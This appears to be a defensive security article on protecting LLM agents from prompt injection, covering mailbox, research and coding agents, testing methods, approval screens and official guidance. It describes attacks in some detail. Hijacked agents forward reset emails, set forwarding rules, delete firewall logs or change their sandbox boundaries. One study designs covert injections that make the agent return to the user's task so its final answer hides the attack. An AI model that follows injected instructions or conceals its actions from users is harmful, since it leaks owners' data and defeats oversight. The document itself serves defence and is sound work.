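The 0.2% figure is illustrative, but it is close to GPT-6 Astra's average of 0.21% in OpenAI's tests. Claude Fable 5.1's two published rates, 0.1% and 9.26%, would give 10 and 926 successes. Test averages include many failed drafts, but a real attacker would send the best one. A payload that works half the time would hijack 5,000 agents, and the replayed attacks from the Gray Swan competition suggest that such payloads exist.

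The true number could also be far below 20. Most injected text on public pages is crude, many agents lack the permission an attacker needs, and a provider might block the payload after the first few thefts. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation with several rates and exposure counts.

### A read-only research assistant

Suppose an assistant reads web pages and writes reports for a company's analysts. It can't change anything, but each request for a page can carry information to the page's owner. The developer should therefore give it no access to mailboxes, shared drives or memories from other conversations, and its browser shouldn't be signed in to any analyst's accounts. This removes its access to private data, one part of the lethal trifecta.

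An analyst who wants to compare the report with internal files can use a separate session with no web access. An injection that remained in the report could still distort the comparison, but it couldn't send the files out as long as the application doesn't load images or links from the answer.

The analyst's question may itself be confidential, for instance if it names a company the employer hopes to buy. The analyst has little else to confirm, so the harness can ask for confirmation before it opens any address the model has composed. Alternatively, it can use a check like OpenAI's, which allows only addresses already known to be public.

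The main remaining danger is a false report. The harness should log every address it opens and keep a copy of each page, so that an analyst can trace a surprising claim to its source. The company can easily withdraw a report but can't easily undo a purchase based on one, so someone should check the sources before a decision of that size.

### A mailbox assistant

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger is allowed to email an assistant's owner, but not to search her mailbox or send email from her account. After the assistant reads a stranger's email, the harness should therefore switch off the search and send tools for the rest of the session. The assistant can still summarise the email and draft a reply.

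A morning summary covers emails from many people, and under this rule the least trusted sender would determine the whole session's privileges. The harness can isolate each email by having a separate model instance summarise it, as in the map-reduce pattern.

Developers should completely remove access that the assistant rarely needs, such as the ability to delete mail permanently or change account settings. An attacker who can change settings could add a forwarding rule and keep receiving mail long after the original attack. The harness can also withhold password reset messages and login codes from the model.

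An email assistant should need its owner's confirmation before it sends an attachment or any message to a new recipient. Deleted mail can stay in a recoverable folder for a month, and outgoing mail can be held for ten minutes. The log should record which emails were in the model's input at each tool call. If someone later discovers a hostile email, the developer can find every assistant that processed it and see what each one did next.

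Some companies want an agent to answer customers with nobody approving the replies. The same rule suggests giving the agent only the records of the customer it is answering, and letting it send messages only to the address on file. A hostile customer could then extract little beyond their own data.

### A coding agent with credentials

A coding agent reads untrusted files and error messages throughout its work, so the harness can't switch off its tools the first time it reads one. Instead, the environment has to limit what the agent can do. The agent can work in a disposable container that holds one repository and no personal keys or production passwords. When it needs to contact an external service, software outside the container can add the credential to the request, so the model never sees it. If the agent must hold a token itself, the token should cover only the current job and expire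 when the job ends.

Common restrictions on agents can fail. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel, who said that lists of allowed commands made some attacks easier because the agent already had approval for the commands it needed. Fogel also described attacks in which the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Developers should therefore keep the sandbox's settings somewhere the agent can't write. Limiting which servers the container can contact is more dependable than listing allowed commands, since many ordinary development commands can run arbitrary code.

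Jobs that publish releases should not share tokens, caches or machines with the agent. A person should approve releases, new dependencies, changes to build scripts and merges into the main branch, because these can run the agent's code outside its container. Version control makes most edits easy to undo, but nobody can recall a stolen key or a release that thousands of people have installed.

Developers should also protect logs. The six agencies describe an agent with broad write access that follows a prompt to install a security patch and then delete the firewall's logs. They recommend denying agents write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

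### Testing the assembled application

Developers can begin by replacing the model with a script that requests the tool calls an attacker would want, such as forwarding a password reset email to an outside address. If the harness allows a call, only the model's judgement can prevent it when the application is in use. The harness is ordinary code, which usually responds the same way every time, so this test needs few repetitions.

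In the next test, testers attack a copy of the complete application with the same prompts, connectors, permissions and safeguards that customers get. The copy contains invented secrets, and the testers plant payloads wherever outside text can enter, including attachments, tool descriptions and stored memories. They run an adaptive search and also resend the best payloads unchanged, and a program checks whether a secret left the system. Testers can change the model or the harness one at a time to find out which is responsible for a failure. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method of this kind from a study of 14 models.

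If all of *N* independent attack attempts fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 failed attempts, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. These numbers are a rough guide, because an adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent.

Developers should repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompts, connectors or permissions. David C also recommends monitoring the live system for failed tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so their early failures may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

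### What human approval catches

A person can easily stop an action that is plainly out of place, such as an email to an unknown address when the user asked only for a summary. People do much worse when approval requests are frequent, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

If an application asks a user to approve 50 requests a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, an attack would appear about once every 200 days. The user would learn from all the other requests that reading them is a waste of time. An application that asks only about rare and irreversible actions is more likely to get the user's attention.

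The approval screen also has to be trustworthy, because a hijacked model may write a convincing explanation for a harmful request. The list of agent risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, includes agents that manipulate people into unsafe actions, according to Auth0. The harness should build the screen from the tool call, showing the full recipient and text. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, as the six agencies recommend, and the agent should never make that decision.

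SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) argues that the WhatsApp attack made approval prompts irrelevant. This claim is too strong, because an approval prompt that showed the whole outgoing message would have revealed the stolen chats.

### Attacks that leave no trace in the answer

If the user doesn't approve actions beforehand, the agent's final answer may be their only chance to notice an attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how often that answer reveals the attack. It calls a successful attack overt if the answer reveals the injected action and covert if it doesn't.

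They first examined 2,087 successful attacks on four models in AgentDojo. In 68% of the covert cases, the agent went back to the user's task after carrying out the injected one. In 71% of the overt cases, it stopped after the injected action. The researchers' explanation is that an agent's final answer tends to describe whatever it did last.

They then designed an attack that exploits this by presenting the injected task as a follow-up from the user and instructing the agent to return to the original request afterwards. The table shows the results for 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal, with no defence and with Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's task.

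| Model | Succeeded, no defence | Covert, no defence | Succeeded, Task Shield | Covert, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% | 17.9% |

Task Shield prevented most of the attacks, but 74% to 96% of those that succeeded were covert. A developer who counted only the attacks users reported would miss most of the successful ones.

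An older attack, ChatInject, succeeded about as often against Llama (32.1% of cases) but was covert in only 2.6%. Adding the instruction to return to the user's task raised its covert rate to 26.3%. The same addition raised the success rate of a plain injected command on Qwen from 3.1% to 22.6%.

The four models are old, so these success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge whether an answer revealed the attack, and they tested only single requests. In a longer conversation, the user might notice signs of the attack later.

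The harness always has access to the tool calls, so it can give the user its own list of what the agent did, such as "1 email sent" with the recipient's address. The model can't leave anything out of this list. But the list helps only if it is short enough to read, and it comes too late for an action that can't be undone.

### Where the official guidance differs

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises constraining the agent with ordinary code and letting whoever owns the remaining risk decide whether it is tolerable. The six agencies, which include the Centre, are stricter and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced their guidance on 1 May.

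Read literally, that rule would prohibit an assistant for almost any business mailbox. David C's test would allow one if the owner could tolerate the worst an injection might do. The stricter rule suits the guidance's audience, which includes governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but most companies that want a mail assistant will find David C's test more useful.

The agencies and David C also differ in emphasis on filters. The agencies recommend filters for prompt injection but describe input controls as only a partial remedy. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording an attack. A developer can follow both by using a filter as an extra layer of defense and never as a reason to widen permissions.

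OWASP (2026) ranked prompt injection first in its latest list of risks for language model applications, published in August. According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and data from 7,714 incidents for about 25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few recorded incidents involved prompt injection, so its first place mainly reflects experts' fears.

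TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains that OWASP's separate list for agents adds a principle of "least agency", which means that an agent should have only as much autonomy as its task requires. This goes further than limiting permissions. Two assistants may both have permission to send mail, but one that has to ask first has less agency.

The US standards agency NIST offers developers the least immediate help. A draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November classifies attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt its standard security controls, plans versions for single agents and groups of agents but has not published them. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI in general.)

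NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers agents that take significant actions without instructions from their operator or an adversary. That excludes a mail assistant that obeys a stranger's email, because it is following an adversary's instructions. The advice on monitoring and keeping evidence would still be useful.

### Do better models justify wider permissions?

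The case for wider permissions became much stronger in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's browser test, in which no attack got past Opus 5 with auto mode on. Documented losses are rare, and Anthropic's classifier catches dangerous commands far more often than people do. Restrictions slow users down every day, whether or not anyone attacks them.

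Willison agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. He argues that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where the participants in the June challenge failed. Rehberger's attack on auto mode, a month after the browser test, supports his argument.

Suppose a share *q* of an agent's tasks contain a hostile payload, the agent obeys the payload with probability *p*, and each successful attack costs *H*. An extra permission is worth granting, on average, if its benefit per task is greater than the expected loss, *qpH*. If one task in 10,000 contains a payload, *p* is 0.2% and *H* is $1 million, the expected loss is 20 cents per task, so a permission that saves the user a dollar's worth of time is worthwhile. If an attacker targets the company and one task in 100 contains a payload,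 the expected loss rises to $20 per task, and the same permission is no longer worthwhile.

A more resistant model lowers *p*, but wider permissions raise *H* and give attackers a reason to raise *q*. The average is a poor guide for a company that couldn't survive losing $1 million. David C sees a precedent in SQL injection, which peaked around 2010. Many websites depended on databases by then, but few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

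The progress of 2026 justifies letting agents do more reversible work on their own, such as filing mail or editing code on a separate branch. Irreversible actions that could do serious harm still need supervision, because a developer can't realistically run the millions of attempts needed to show that the risk is low enough. Small irreversible actions can be acceptable if the harness limits the total harm they can do. For example, if each purchasing agent can spend at most $50 a day, 20 hijacked agents can spend at most $1,000 a day in total.
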